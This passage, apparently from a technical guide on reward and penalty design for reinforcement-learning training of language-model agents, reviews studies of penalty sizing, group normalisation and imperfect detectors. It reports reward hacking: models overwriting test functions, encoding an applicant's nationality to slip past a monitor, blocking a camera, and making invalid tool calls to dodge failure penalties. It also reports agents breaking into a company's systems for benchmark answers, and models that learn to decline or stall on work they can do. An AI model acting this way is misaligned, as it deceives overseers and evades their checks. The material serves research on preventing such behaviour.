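The larger deductions barely increase the pressure against tampering, but they make the honest failure's advantage positive, so training reinforces failing. At −100, success and failure get almost the same advantage. Dropping the division by the standard deviation preserves the gap between them, but the honest failure still gets a positive advantage. Li and Shi normalise the penalty separately, which keeps it from distorting the outcome signal.

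**Setting the return to zero** cancels the reward for a rollout that breaks a rule, however large that reward was. But it also improves negative returns, so an agent heading for −0.4 in the first table can raise its return to 0 by breaking a rule. The penalty doesn't grow with repeated violations, so after the first one the agent has no reason to avoid a second. And if every early rollout in a group skips verification, every return is 0 and the group contributes nothing to training.

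**A fixed low score** avoids the first two faults. In the table, one violation sets the return to −1, below the return of any honest episode, and each further violation subtracts 0.1. *Lean4AgenticRL* does something similar for single steps by capping the reward of flagged steps. A group in which every rollout commits exactly one violation still gives no learning signal, because every return is −1.

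**Ending the episode** at the violation prevents further damage and saves computation, but it also spares the agent any penalties it would have received later. Suppose each step carries a penalty of 0.05 and the environment doesn't let the agent close the task while the service is down. An agent that has found nothing after 8 of 20 steps stands to lose another 0.6. If editing the health test ends the episode, the agent avoids that loss, so even with a deduction of 0.5 for the edit, it comes out 0.1 ahead. When the environment ends the episode, it should therefore subtract the penalties for the unused steps as well as the deduction for the violation.

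Ending the episode when the agent breaks a rule also limits what it can practise. A policy that often breaks rules will rarely reach the later phases, and it never learns to recover from a mistake. Ending the episode therefore suits irreversible actions better than recoverable mistakes, such as a repair made too early.

**A learned multiplier** lets the trainer find the size of the deduction. The designer sets a limit d on the average number of violations per episode, and the trainer maximises

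average return − λ × (average violations − d)

After each batch of rollouts, it updates the multiplier λ:

new λ = the larger of 0 and λ + η × (average violations − d)

Here η (eta) controls how fast λ changes. With d = 0.01, η = 0.5 and an average of 0.41 violations, λ rises by 0.2 per batch. If a shortcut earns 1 and λ starts at 0, the deduction takes five batches to match the gain, and until then training reinforces the shortcut. Starting λ at a higher value avoids this.

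The limit applies to the average, so a policy that breaks the rule in one episode out of a hundred satisfies it. That may be acceptable for skipping a health test but not for deleting a customer's data. If the trainer can't find a policy that meets the limit, λ keeps growing and causes the same distortion as an enormous deduction.

**Ranking violations ahead of reward** ensures that no reward can make up for a violation. The trainer ranks the policy with fewer violations higher and compares rewards only when the violations are equal. This is called *lexicographic* ordering.

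*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) covers both approaches. AJAR, an earlier system that Alcaraz worked on, converts a judgement of the agent's conduct into a number and combines it with the task reward. The thesis's own system uses a form of lexicographic selection, and a separate component reasons about which norms apply in each situation.

As the table shows, ranking places an honest failure above a success with one violation. This is a drawback when the violation is minor, because training will favour an agent that does nothing over one that completes the task with that violation. Ranking is therefore best kept for the few actions that no result could justify. Measured violation rates are also rarely equal, so the trainer has to treat small differences as ties, or the reward will almost never affect the ranking.

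Exceptions to a rule create a loophole under all of these forms. Alcaraz studies *norm avoidance*, in which an agent games the norms, including cases where the agent itself causes the condition that suspends a norm. If the designer waives verification whenever the test system is offline, an agent could take it offline to skip verification. An exception should depend on something the agent can't change, such as the opening alert.

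### Penalising detected hacks or filtering them out

Once a detector flags a rollout, the trainer can penalise it or leave it out of training. Wong and colleagues compared these options in their coding environment. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO for 400 steps on 992 programming problems. The model initially solved about 20% of them. A program that compiled earned a reward of 0.5, and one that passed all the tests earned a further 3. They counted a response as a hack if it passed the model's own `run_tests` but failed the real tests.

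Each condition had ten runs with different random seeds. They classed a run as hacking if hacks came to outnumber correct answers or if the share of correct answers collapsed. Without any intervention, all ten runs met this definition. The interventions were:

- **Penalty.** The trainer subtracted 3 from a flagged response in the standard version, so a detected hack earned 0.5, the same as an honest wrong answer that compiled.
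- **Screening.** The trainer removed flagged responses before computing the group's advantages, so their rewards neither encouraged nor discouraged anything.

Screening failed in four of the ten runs even with perfect labels, although no hack contributed to the reward signal. The labels covered only responses that both overwrote the tests and contained a wrong solution. Correct responses that overwrote the tests stayed in training with full reward, as did failed attempts at overwriting.

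Screening can favour overwriting. Suppose ten responses successfully overwrite the tests, and two of them also solve the problem. Screening removes the other eight, so the remaining two earn an average of 3.5, while honest responses with the same 20% solve rate earn an average of 1.1. Overwriting therefore appears to go with solving the problem. With a penalty instead of screening, all ten responses stay in, and their average is also 1.1. The better fix is to flag the overwriting itself, whether or not the solution is right.

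This failure is easy to miss. In the same researchers' preliminary tests, which used three shorter runs per method, hacking under perfect screening reached only 0.9%. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, an earlier version of the study, reported that the best interventions performed about as well as training without the loophole, with no significant increase in hacking. The later paper concludes that no method fully prevented hacking without affecting performance.

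### How accurate the detector has to be

Wong and colleagues also simulated imperfect monitors by randomly flipping correct labels until 90%, 70% or 50% were right. More accurate monitors led to less hacking and better programs. At 90% accuracy, the average reward was about 0.8 for a hack and about 1.25 for an honest attempt.

Real monitors did worse than their accuracy suggested. Before training, a language-model judge classified 86% of test responses correctly and a probe 76%. Most runs that used them for penalties still ended in hacking, and the simulated monitor with 70% accuracy did as well or better. A real monitor repeatedly misses the same kinds of hack, so a policy can learn which ones go unpenalized, which it can't do when the errors are random.

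The model also solved more test problems when trained with a more capable judge: 19.4%, compared with 12.7% for the original judge, which was barely more than before training. The two judges had been almost equally accurate on responses collected beforehand, so a monitor's accuracy on such responses poorly predicts how well it will work once a model is trained against it.

The researchers also could not compensate for a weak monitor by adjusting the penalty. Half the standard penalty failed to reduce hacking. When they doubled the standard penalty and made it proportional to the probe's score, 40% of runs collapsed into producing only incorrect programs. Using easier problems helped more reliably. On a set where the model initially solved 49%, only 60% of unmonitored runs ended in hacking, compared with all of them on the hard set. Honest attempts succeeded more often on the easier set, so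 the shortcut had less of an advantage.

Two other studies support using penalties, though they tested different versions. *Countdown-Code* (2026) started from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that had learned to hack from its fine-tuning examples. Fixed deductions for detected hacks brought the hacking rate below 20%, and performance on the real task recovered. Larger deductions worked better. Removing the hacks from the examples before fine-tuning worked better still, and kept hacking near zero throughout the later reinforcement learning. Filtering is therefore more promising before a model has learned to hack than while it is exploring.

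*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) changes the advantage of a flagged rollout rather than its reward. Multiplying the advantage by a discount worked better than subtracting from it. The discount applied mainly to hacks with high rewards and not to rollouts with almost no reward, so it largely avoids softening scores that are already low. Both methods substantially reduced hacking in Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters while restoring their coding performance.

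### Penalties when every attempt fails

A penalty can change how an agent works even if the agent never completes the task. Li and Shi trained an 8-billion-parameter model to fix bugs from SWE-smith, a collection of software-repair tasks graded with hidden tests. They penalised the model for editing code without testing it and for re-running a command that had failed, and gave it credit for running tests and for making edits that a program could verify.

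The model fixed essentially no bugs, with or without these signals. Under the outcome reward alone, every group contained only failures, and the agent kept taking about 1.5 productive actions per episode. With the added signals, that number rose to 6.5 in one run and 11.4 in the other. The agent also ran tests more often, reaching 7.6 and 12.9 times per episode, while untested edits and repeated errors fell towards zero.

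Li and Shi acknowledge that part of the change is automatic, because the credit rewards running tests. More frequent testing may also explain some of the fall in untested edits. Because the agent fixed no bugs, the experiment can't show whether it used the test results. The experiment does show an advantage of deductions over setting the reward to zero, since every outcome reward was already 0 and zeroing it for untested edits would have taught the agent nothing.

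### When nobody can recognise the shortcut

All of these penalties require a person or program to recognise the violation. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a training method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, for cases where that isn't possible. It targets *multi-step* reward hacks, which need at least two steps, none of them sufficient alone.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, training reinforces an action according to the rewards that follow it:

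value of an action = its own reward + expected later rewards

MONA removes the later rewards and replaces them with an overseer's judgement of whether the action will be useful:

value of an action = its own reward + the overseer's approval

In the repair example, suppose an agent lowers the threshold of the health test at step 3 and closes the incident at step 7. Ordinary training passes the reward for closing back to step 3, so it reinforces the edit. Under MONA, the edit receives only its own reward, which is zero, plus whatever approval the overseer gives it. The edit therefore gains nothing unless it looks useful to the overseer in its own right, even if the overseer doesn't recognise it as tampering.

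Farquhar and colleagues compared the methods in three small environments, giving both the same rewards in each:

| Task | Multi-step shortcut | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write tests, then a program that those tests grade | Write correct but trivial tests | High measured reward, poor results on separate tests | Lower measured reward, better results on separate tests |
| Summarise a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary | Hide the nationality in the wording | Decisions depended on nationality | Decisions did not depend on nationality |
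| Push one box into a hole while a camera watches | Block the camera and push in two boxes | Blocked the camera | Pushed in one box |

The first two tasks used Gemini 1.5 Flash, with ten runs per method for the programming task and five for the loan task. In the loan task, the correct decision always matched the applicant's nationality but matched the sign of their cash flow only 70% of the time, so the agent could gain by covertly passing on nationality. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The ordinary agent learned to get around the monitor by describing the same finances more negatively for some nationalities. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinary agent's accuracy fell sharply, while the MONA agent's stayed the same.

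The result depends on where the approval comes from. In another version of the loan task, approval depended on the outcome when a fixed copy of the model made the decision from the summary. The agent again learned to encode nationality, because this improved the copy's decisions and therefore the approval. Overseers must therefore judge whether a step looks sensible without observing how it turns out.

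The main drawback of this restriction is that an agent can't learn an unexpected strategy that works well unless the overseer can see its value in advance. Designers can count rewards a few steps ahead during training, which often improves performance but makes multi-step hacks more likely. MONA also requires judging every step instead of making the single check at the end that an outcome reward needs.

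MONA does not protect against a hack that fits into a single step. In the programming task, an agent could still write code that recognised the test inputs and returned the expected answers. Qwen3-4B also overwrote `run_tests` within a single response, so MONA would not have prevented it. A designer therefore has to choose steps small enough to evaluate. If one command can both change the health test and close the incident, the environment needs to separate those actions.

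In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring first, arguing that reward hacking was still detectable and the stakes were low. The claim about low stakes is weaker now. Wong and colleagues mention a 2026 incident in which agents running an internal OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get the answers to a cybersecurity benchmark. Even so, the evidence for MONA comes from two-step episodes and a toy grid, so how much it would reduce performance in a task with dozens of steps is unknown.

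*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* describes a newer method that also avoids the need to detect particular hacks. It adds a training penalty when the model's predictions for the words of the *prompt* drift from those of a reference model, but leaves the model's responses free to change. This is meant to keep the model's understanding of the task stable while it learns to do the task better. On three tasks, hack rates stayed below 3%, compared with up to 100% under standard training. The method doesn't need an overseer's approval or a list of forbidden actions, but it gives a designer no direct way to require a particular phase such as verification.

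## Setting the size of each penalty

A penalty should be large enough that the shortcut earns less than honest work, but small enough that an agent that sometimes breaks a rule by accident still does better by continuing than by giving up. A designer can estimate both limits before training from a few averages, though the training method and any bounds on the reward can change the penalty's effect.

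### The range for a precondition penalty

Suppose the designer of the repair example has removed the query bonus, gives 1 for closing the incident with the service healthy, and deducts 0.02 for every step. Each unmet precondition costs a further p. Early rollouts show three kinds of behaviour:

| Policy | Steps | Success | Violations per episode | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful work | 7 | 30% | 0.5 | 0.30 − 0.14 − 0.5p = 0.16 − 0.5p |
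| Guessing a repair, then closing | 2 | 25% | 1 | 0.25 − 0.04 − p = 0.21 − p |
| Quitting at once | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The careful agent's violations are accidents, such as naming a component whose logs it hasn't read. With no penalty, guessing earns the most. Careful work beats guessing if

0.16 − 0.5p > 0.21 − p, so p > 0.10

and it beats quitting if

0.16 − 0.5p > 0, so p < 0.32

A penalty of 0.20 therefore works. Careful work then earns 0.06, guessing 0.01 and quitting 0.

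If careful work succeeds only 22% of the time, it earns 0.08 − 0.5p. The penalty p would have to be above 0.26 for careful work to beat guessing and below 0.16 for it to beat quitting, so no penalty makes careful work the best policy. Guessing is best up to a penalty of 0.21, and quitting is best above that.

A penalty size can work only if careful work earns more reward *per violation* than the shortcut before any penalty is applied. In the first case, careful work earns 0.16 ÷ 0.5 = 0.32 per violation, and guessing, the shortcut, earns 0.21. In the second case, the figure for careful work falls to 0.16. No penalty size works once the success rate of careful work drops to 24.5%.

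The designer then has to change something other than the penalty. Easier tasks raise the success rate, and demonstrations can both raise it and reduce accidental violations. At 22% success but only 0.2 violations per episode, any penalty between about 0.16 and 0.40 works. Removing the step cost may also help, because it takes 0.14 from careful work and only 0.04 from guessing. Without it, the range at 22% success and 0.5 violations per episode would be 0.06 to 0.44.

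These estimates need more data than designers usually collect. With 50 careful rollouts, a measured success rate of 30% has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be 22%. Distinguishing 30% from 22% takes a few hundred rollouts. The range of suitable penalties also changes during training. Once careful work succeeds more than 35% of the time, it beats guessing even without a penalty, provided that guessing hasn't improved too.

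### A hard penalty with an imperfect detector

For a forbidden shortcut such as tampering with the health test, the calculation has to include the detector's mistakes. Let V be the average return of honest work and g the extra return from the shortcut. The detector flags a share d of the episodes with the shortcut and a share f of the honest ones. With a hard penalty H, honest work earns V − fH and the shortcut earns V + g − dH. Honest work comes out ahead if

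H > g ÷ (d − f)

and it beats quitting, which earns 0, if

H < V ÷ f

With g = 0.05, d = 0.5, f = 0.06 and V = 0.30, the penalty must lie between 0.114 and 5. The range is wide, even though the detector misses half the cheating, because the agent gains so little from the shortcut.

No penalty size works when honest work rarely succeeds. If honest work earns an average reward of 0.05 and the shortcut earns 1, then g is 0.95. With the same detector, the penalty would have to exceed 2.16 to deter the shortcut, but any penalty above 0.83 would make the expected reward for honest work negative. Designers would need a better detector or an easier task rather than a larger penalty.

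The rate f is the share of honest episodes that the detector flags, but published figures often measure something else. Li and Shi tested a language model as a critic of its own rule-breaking. It caught every violation with a precision of 0.94, so 6 of every 100 flags were wrong, which they call a false-positive rate of about 6%. The rate f would be 6% if those 6 wrong flags came from 100 honest episodes, but 60% if they came from only 10 because nearly every episode broke a rule. At 60%, the upper limit in the example would fall from 5 to 0.5.

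Even this fairly precise critic was a poor basis for a penalty. In customer-service tasks with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, Li and Shi applied the same penalty scheme using either the critic or an exact rule. Training with the rule resulted in 0.38 violations per episode and 33% success, compared with 0.94 violations and no success with the critic. A frozen copy of the critic did no better, so they attribute the failure to the critic's incorrect flags rather than to its changes during training. This evidence is thin, however, because there were only three runs, and the reported spread is what one complete success and two complete failures would produce.

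### Worst-case sizes from theory

Older reinforcement learning theory asks how large a penalty must be to work whatever the other rewards are. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, study tasks without discounting in which an unsafe state ends the episode. They derive this size:

penalty = (largest reward − smallest reward) × D ÷ C

D is the longest expected time to the end of an episode. C measures how much the agent's choices, rather than chance, determine whether it ends up safe. C is 1 when actions have certain effects and approaches 0 as outcomes become random. With any larger penalty, every optimal policy minimizes the probability of reaching an unsafe state.

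The formula allows for the worst possible reward, so it gives large penalties. In the repair example, the reward for a single step lies between −0.02 and 0.98, D is 20, and C is 1 if the agent can always avoid tampering, which gives a penalty of 20. But if tampering ends the episode without the reward for closing, the agent gains only by avoiding the remaining step costs. These total at most 0.40, so any penalty above 0.40 is enough. The theorem's wording implies that any penalty smaller than the formula's would fail, which can't be true for every reward.

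A penalty that is too large can also slow learning. Nangue Tasse and colleagues found this when they tried penalties from 0 to 5 in a small grid world with lava. Their practical method replaces the formula with the gap between the highest and lowest returns that the agent has learned to predict. GRPO doesn't learn such predictions, so a designer who uses it has to calculate the penalty by hand.

Discounting raises the required size when the penalty comes late. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022), an unsafe action leads to an unsafe state within H steps, after which the agent pays a cost at every step forever. If ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1, the reasoning in the paper gives

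cost per step > 1 ÷ γᴴ − 1

To offset discounting, a penalty applied 20 steps late must be 22% larger than an immediate one when the discount factor γ is 0.99, and 720% larger when γ is 0.9. Language models are usually trained without discounting, in which case a late penalty needs no such increase.

### How group-relative training changes the size

All of these calculations compare average returns. Because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, the same deduction can have very different effects. The table shows the advantages in groups of four where one failed rollout broke a rule:

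| Group | Penalty | Success | Failure, no violation | Failure with the violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four failures | 0.01 | None in group | 0.577 | −1.732 |
| Four failures | 1 | None in group | 0.577 | −1.732 |
| One success, three failures | 0.01 | 1.732 | −0.570 | −0.593 |
| One success, three failures | 1 | 1.414 | 0 | −1.414 |

In a group of failures, a penalty of 0.01 has exactly the same effect as a penalty of 1. The penalty is the only difference between the rollouts, and the division stretches it to full size. When one rollout succeeds, the small penalty almost vanishes. (Some programs use a slightly different standard deviation, which gives 0.5 and −1.5 in the first two rows, again for either penalty.)

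Dividing by the group's standard deviation can reverse the incentive the designer calculated. In a group with three careful rollouts and one that quits, where the only penalty is the step cost of 0.02, a careful rollout earns 0.16 on average and quitting earns 0, so training should discourage quitting. But all three careful rollouts fail about a third of the time. They then return −0.14 each, and the quitter's return of 0 gives it an advantage of +1.732. Averaged over every combination of success and failure, the quitter's advantage is +0.23, so training makes quitting more likely. Without the division, the average would be −0.12.

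Larger groups help because they are less likely to contain only failures. In a group of seven careful rollouts and one that quits, the quitter's average advantage is −0.11, which correctly discourages quitting. But if the success rate of careful rollouts falls to 22%, the quitter's average advantage becomes +0.26, which encourages quitting even though careful work still earns 0.08 on average and quitting earns nothing.

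### Why Li and Shi keep two channels

Li and Shi explain the effect with the variance of the rewards within a group. If the total reward is R = O + βP, where O is the outcome reward, P the signal from the rules and β its weight, then

Var(R) = Var(O) + β²Var(P) + 2βCov(O, P)

When every rollout fails or every rollout succeeds, Var(O) and the covariance are both 0. All the variation then comes from the rules, and the standard deviation is β times that of P, so dividing by it cancels β, as the first two rows of the table show.

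The covariance matters when violations go together with success. Suppose four of eight rollouts succeed by breaking a rule and earn 1 before any penalty, while the other four break no rule, fail and earn 0. A penalty of 0.2 lowers the successes to 0.8, but after normalisation the advantages are still +1 and −1, the same as without a penalty. A penalty of 0.9 gives the same result. At 1, every rollout earns 0 and the group contributes no training signal. At 1.1, the signs flip and training reinforces the failures. In such a group, the penalty's size matters only in whether it is below, equal to or above 1.

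Normalising the outcome reward and the rule signal separately, as Li and Shi do, avoids this. They say the outcome reward would otherwise dilute or overwhelm the rule signal, which is usually sparse. In the group of eight, a rule signal with weight w would reduce the successes' advantage from 1 to 1 − w, so the penalty's effect would again grow with its weight.

Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, reach the same design from the learned multiplier, which raises a penalty while violations exceed a limit. They show that with one shared divisor, a penalty's effective weight is

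λ × (standard deviation of the violations ÷ standard deviation of the total)

The total includes every term, so raising the multiplier for one rule also changes the weight of the task reward and of all the other rules. When a trainer adjusts several multipliers at once, the right value for each keeps changing as the others change. Girgis and colleagues tested this in a grid world with lava and a battery to keep charged, allowing a violation rate of 1% for each rule and training for 512,000 episodes. Normalising the terms separately made learning more stable. In simulated driving and on mathematics problems, it also improved adherence to the limits, with task performance as good or better.

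With separate normalisation, the size of the raw deduction no longer matters, because deductions of 0.01 and 1 produce the same normalised signal. The penalty's strength depends instead on the weight applied after normalisation and on how common the violation is. In a group of eight, a single offender gets −2.65 before weighting, while four offenders get −1 each. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't exactly preserve the original trade-off between reward and violations. The range of 0.10 to 0.32 can't be used directly as a range of weights, so the designer has to find the weight by experiment.

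The method also protects only terms that have their own channel. A per-step penalty included in the outcome reward would still grow to full size in a group where every attempt failed.

### When changing a weight does little

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, tested separate normalisation on ordinary rewards. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to call tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for correct format, and averaged five runs:

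| Training method | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO on the summed rewards | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| The same without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| Separate normalisation | 32.8% | 80.7% |

Without the division, the arithmetic of average returns applies again, but in this experiment the model never learned the format. Dropping the division is therefore not a safe default when the reward has several parts.

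Liu, Dong and colleagues also found that weights can have little influence when one part of the reward is much easier to earn. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, with one reward for the right answer and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. Training with GRPO and equal weights reduced the share of overlong answers to AIME competition problems from 86% to 2.1%. Lowering the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 changed that share by less than half a percentage point, and only a weight of 0.25 clearly increased it. Under both methods, the model earned nearly the full length reward within the first 100 steps, while its accuracy dipped.

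Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. With separate normalisation, accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, though the share of overlong answers also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. Obeying a rule is likewise often easier than solving the task, so a designer could give a fulfilment credit only in successful episodes. But groups in which every rollout fails would then receive no credit, and Li and Shi found the credit most useful in those groups.

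### When a floor erases the penalty

Some environments clip rewards to a fixed range, often from 0 to 1. A penalty that would take the reward below the minimum then has less effect, or none if the reward is already at the minimum.

In one public environment, agents carry out simulated break-ins in a fixed order of phases, such as scanning a target before attacking it. The environment sets a penalty of 0.08 for acting out of order, but its code limits every step's reward to between 0.000001 and 0.999999, so the trainer receives 0.000001 instead of −0.08. The full deduction goes only into a running total that the environment prints when the agent completes the task.

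After its first mistake, the agent loses a bonus of 0.02 on each phase it completes later, but it loses nothing more for further mistakes. Repeating a finished phase earns 0.01 every time, and the environment sets no step limit of its own. Completing the easiest task without a mistake earns 0.62, which an agent could match by repeating its first scan 62 times.

*SRE Bench*, an environment for repairing online services, has a similar conflict. It lists deductions of 0.30 for a destructive action on the wrong target and 0.50 for permanent data loss, yet it keeps all rewards strictly between 0 and 1. If that limit applies to each step, a destructive step earns almost 0, the same as a harmless step with no reward. If it applies to the episode's total, an agent that has earned 0.10 for reading a log loses at most that 0.10 if it then destroys the data.

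A floor also makes later violations free. The mathematics reward in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, with its 0.3 penalty for circular reasoning and its floor of 0, gives 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25 for five intermediate results. It also deducts 0.5 for a missing answer box:

| Intermediate results reached | Credit | Circular reasoning | No answer box | Both |
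|---|---|---|---|---|
| First three | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First four | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| All five | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 |

The loop penalty subtracts its full 0.3 only from a response that has reached at least four results. A response with four results and no answer box has already lost all its reward, so repeating itself doesn't lower the reward further. The model still learned the single problem in the experiment, with its success rate rising from 3.9% to 92.2%. However, the experiment didn't test the reward without its penalties, so it gives no evidence that the loop penalty helped.

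The advantage of a floor at 0 is that trying never scores worse than quitting. A designer who wants the penalties to count can instead rescale the whole return. If returns run from −0.5 to 1, adding 0.5 and dividing by 1.5 fits them between 0 and 1 without changing their order. The program should do this once per episode, because adding a constant to each step would reward long episodes.

### Auditing a published penalty table

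The same method works on *sre-gym*, the simulated repair environment whose claim of invariance failed earlier. Its *Reward design* document lists a cost of 0.01 per step and four penalties. The last column of this table adds what the violation could gain:

| Violation | Medium tasks | Hard tasks | Possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaring the incident resolved before the checks pass | 0.20 | 0.30 | At most 0.12 in saved steps |
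| Rolling back or isolating the wrong service | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.01 for each query skipped |
| Restarting the right service before removing the cause | 0.08 | 0.12 | None |
| Restarting the wrong service | 0.04 | 0.06 | None |

The first penalty is large enough to outweigh the gain from giving up early. Daksh Verma's configuration file limits episodes to 13 steps, so an agent that gives up on its first step avoids at most 12 more steps, which would have deducted 0.12. Skipping verification hardly needs a penalty once the service is healthy, because the two checks deduct 0.02 for the steps they take and add 0.20 to the final score.

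Whether the second penalty deters guessing depends on the model. Suppose any of the four services could be at fault with equal probability. An agent that undoes releases one by one until it finds the right service makes 1.5 wrong rollbacks on average. On a medium task, each costs 0.09 with its step, for a total of 0.135. An agent that first makes three queries pays 0.03 for them. If it then picks the right service with probability q and otherwise tries the rest at random, it averages 2 × (1 − q) wrong rollbacks. Investigating is cheaper only if

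0.03 + 0.09 × 2 × (1 − q) < 0.135, so q > 0.42

On hard tasks the threshold is 0.37. A weak model that can't interpret the logs stays near 0.25, so its best policy is to skip them. This calculation leaves out effects on the final score. It also leaves out the small credit that *sre-gym* reports for queries, which makes looking at logs somewhat more attractive.

However, the penalty probably won't make such a model do nothing. A correct rollback that contains the fault raises the potential by at least 0.10 and the final score by 0.15. This total gain of at least 0.25 exceeds the average loss from blind guessing on both medium and hard tasks; on hard tasks, that loss is 0.195. The agent therefore has an incentive to keep acting until it learns to use the evidence.

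The two restart penalties are harder to justify. *Reward design* argues that restarting the right service too early is worse than restarting an unrelated one, because the right service picks up the bad state again. But neither restart helps until the cause is gone, so the step cost already discourages both. The unequal penalties also create a problem in group-relative training, where a rollout that restarts an unrelated service scores higher than an otherwise identical one that restarts the right service too soon. If the prompt shows the agent its rewards, the size of the deduction also reveals which service is the right one.

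All four penalties are 50% larger on hard tasks. It isn't clear whether this is right, because a lower success rate raises the minimum penalty and lowers the maximum. The configuration file also lists easy tasks, but the table gives no penalties for them. *sre-gym* had not completed a training run when it published these numbers. Before adopting them, a designer should measure how often the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that *sre-gym* is meant to train identifies the faulty service after three queries.

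## How penalties create new incentives

Even a penalty of the right size changes which behaviour earns the most reward. An agent can avoid the penalty by doing the task properly, but it can also do less, pad the episode with checks, satisfy the judge without following the rule, or switch to an exploit that no rule covers. Penalties for repeated actions, unmet prerequisites and skipped phases can all cause these responses.

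### The inaction trap

An agent that never acts never breaks a rule, so a penalty on its own favours doing nothing. Li and Shi tested this in theorem proving, where the model writes a proof one step at a time and Lean, a proof-checking program, accepts or rejects each step. They trained a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters on competition problems, using five different signals with three runs each:

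| Signal | Result |
|---|---|
| Credit for any step that Lean accepts | Kept solving problems in all three runs |
| Credit for steps that bring the proof closer to completion | Kept solving problems in all three runs |
| The same credit, but only if the proof succeeds | Kept solving problems in all three runs, with the most consistent results |
| Penalty for rejected steps, with no credit or outcome reward | Success fell to about zero in all three runs |
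| Penalty for rejected steps, plus a credit | Success collapsed in two runs and reached 100% in one |

Adding a credit made escape from the trap possible but not reliable. Li and Shi don't say whether this version kept the outcome reward, so its two failures don't show that combining a penalty, a credit and an outcome reward would fail.

The penalty was also misdirected, because penalising rejected steps discourages search. A prover has to try steps that may fail, much as an engineer runs commands to see whether they work.

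In the airline task described earlier, generic rules led to inaction, but rules taken from the airline's policy did not. The agent has to look up a reservation to change it correctly, so giving credit for the look-up drew the agent towards the task. Li and Shi also phased out the policy rules early.

Some policy rules were about content, such as never modifying a basic-economy reservation and never using a payment method missing from the customer's profile. Over 20 iterations with a 4-billion-parameter model, the average reward rose from 0.10 to 0.35 with these rules and from 0.09 to 0.50 with only the outcome reward.

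### When a capable model stops trying

Inaction can spread to tasks that the model is able to do. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, studied a common scoring rule for factual questions: 1 for a right answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. A model that is right with probability q earns q − λ(1 − q) on average by answering, so it should answer only if

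q > λ ÷ (1 + λ)

With λ = 4, the threshold for answering is an 80% chance of being right. Suppose the model is right 95% of the time on half the questions and 20% of the time on the rest. Answering only the first half earns the most, an average of 0.375 per question, compared with 0 for declining everything and −1.125 for answering everything. Training may not find this policy.

Che and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters on a mixture of easy and hard questions, where answering everything lost points. They tested it on 500 questions from the easy group. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 in all three runs. When they forced it to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In a control, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions, and the model kept answering the easy ones.

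Penalties on hard questions also make the model less likely to answer easy ones, because the same parameters control every case, as with the invalid actions in the corridor example. The learning signal for answering is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of answering. This is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only about 0.008 when p is 0.008, so a model that has nearly stopped answering is very slow to start again. Many trainers also penalise drift from the original model, but the corrective effect of that penalty shrinks by the same factor.

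The average reward rises from a negative value towards 0 as the model stops answering, so a designer who watches only the reward curve would see steady improvement and miss the problem.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation makes the problem worse. Once most responses are refusals, a group of eight usually contains at most one answer. GRPO gives that answer an advantage of +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whatever the value of λ. Because the two are equal in size, the effective penalty is 1, and the threshold for answering falls from 80% to 50%. Discarding groups with identical rewards and sampling new ones doesn't prevent the collapse.

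The collapse isn't always permanent. A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed by step 10, stayed collapsed for about 6,000 steps and recovered before step 8,000, long after most designers would have stopped it.

Che and colleagues' remedy is to make answering compulsory during training. The model also gives its confidence c, and the reward is

reward = α × Y + 1 − (Y − c)²

where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The developer applies the threshold only after training, by withholding answers whose confidence is too low.

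The weight α must be greater than 1. If it were 0, a model that was right 30% of the time and reported a confidence of 0.3 would earn 0.79 on average, while one that deliberately answered wrongly and reported 0 would earn 1. With α = 2, the value used in the experiments, the honest attempt earns 1.39 on average and the deliberate error still earns 1.

In three runs, the share of questions the model was confident enough to answer rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The researchers read the model's confidence from its internal activations, so they did not test whether a model could learn to state it in words.

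In the repair example, the same problem could arise if the agent could hand an incident to a person without a penalty. The designer could instead require an attempt in every training episode and decide afterwards which incidents to hand over. Che and colleagues tested only short questions, so this approach is untested on long tasks.

### Neutral exits from a difficult task

An inactive agent can also look careful. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its coding model Composer on real users' reactions. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because the reward did not penalise it for code it had not written. The share of responses with edits would have fallen sharply if Cursor hadn't noticed the trend and changed the reward.

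While training Composer, Cursor discarded examples with invalid tool calls. The model learned to make an invalid call on tasks where it was likely to fail, so it never received the negative reward for failing. Jackson and colleagues fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

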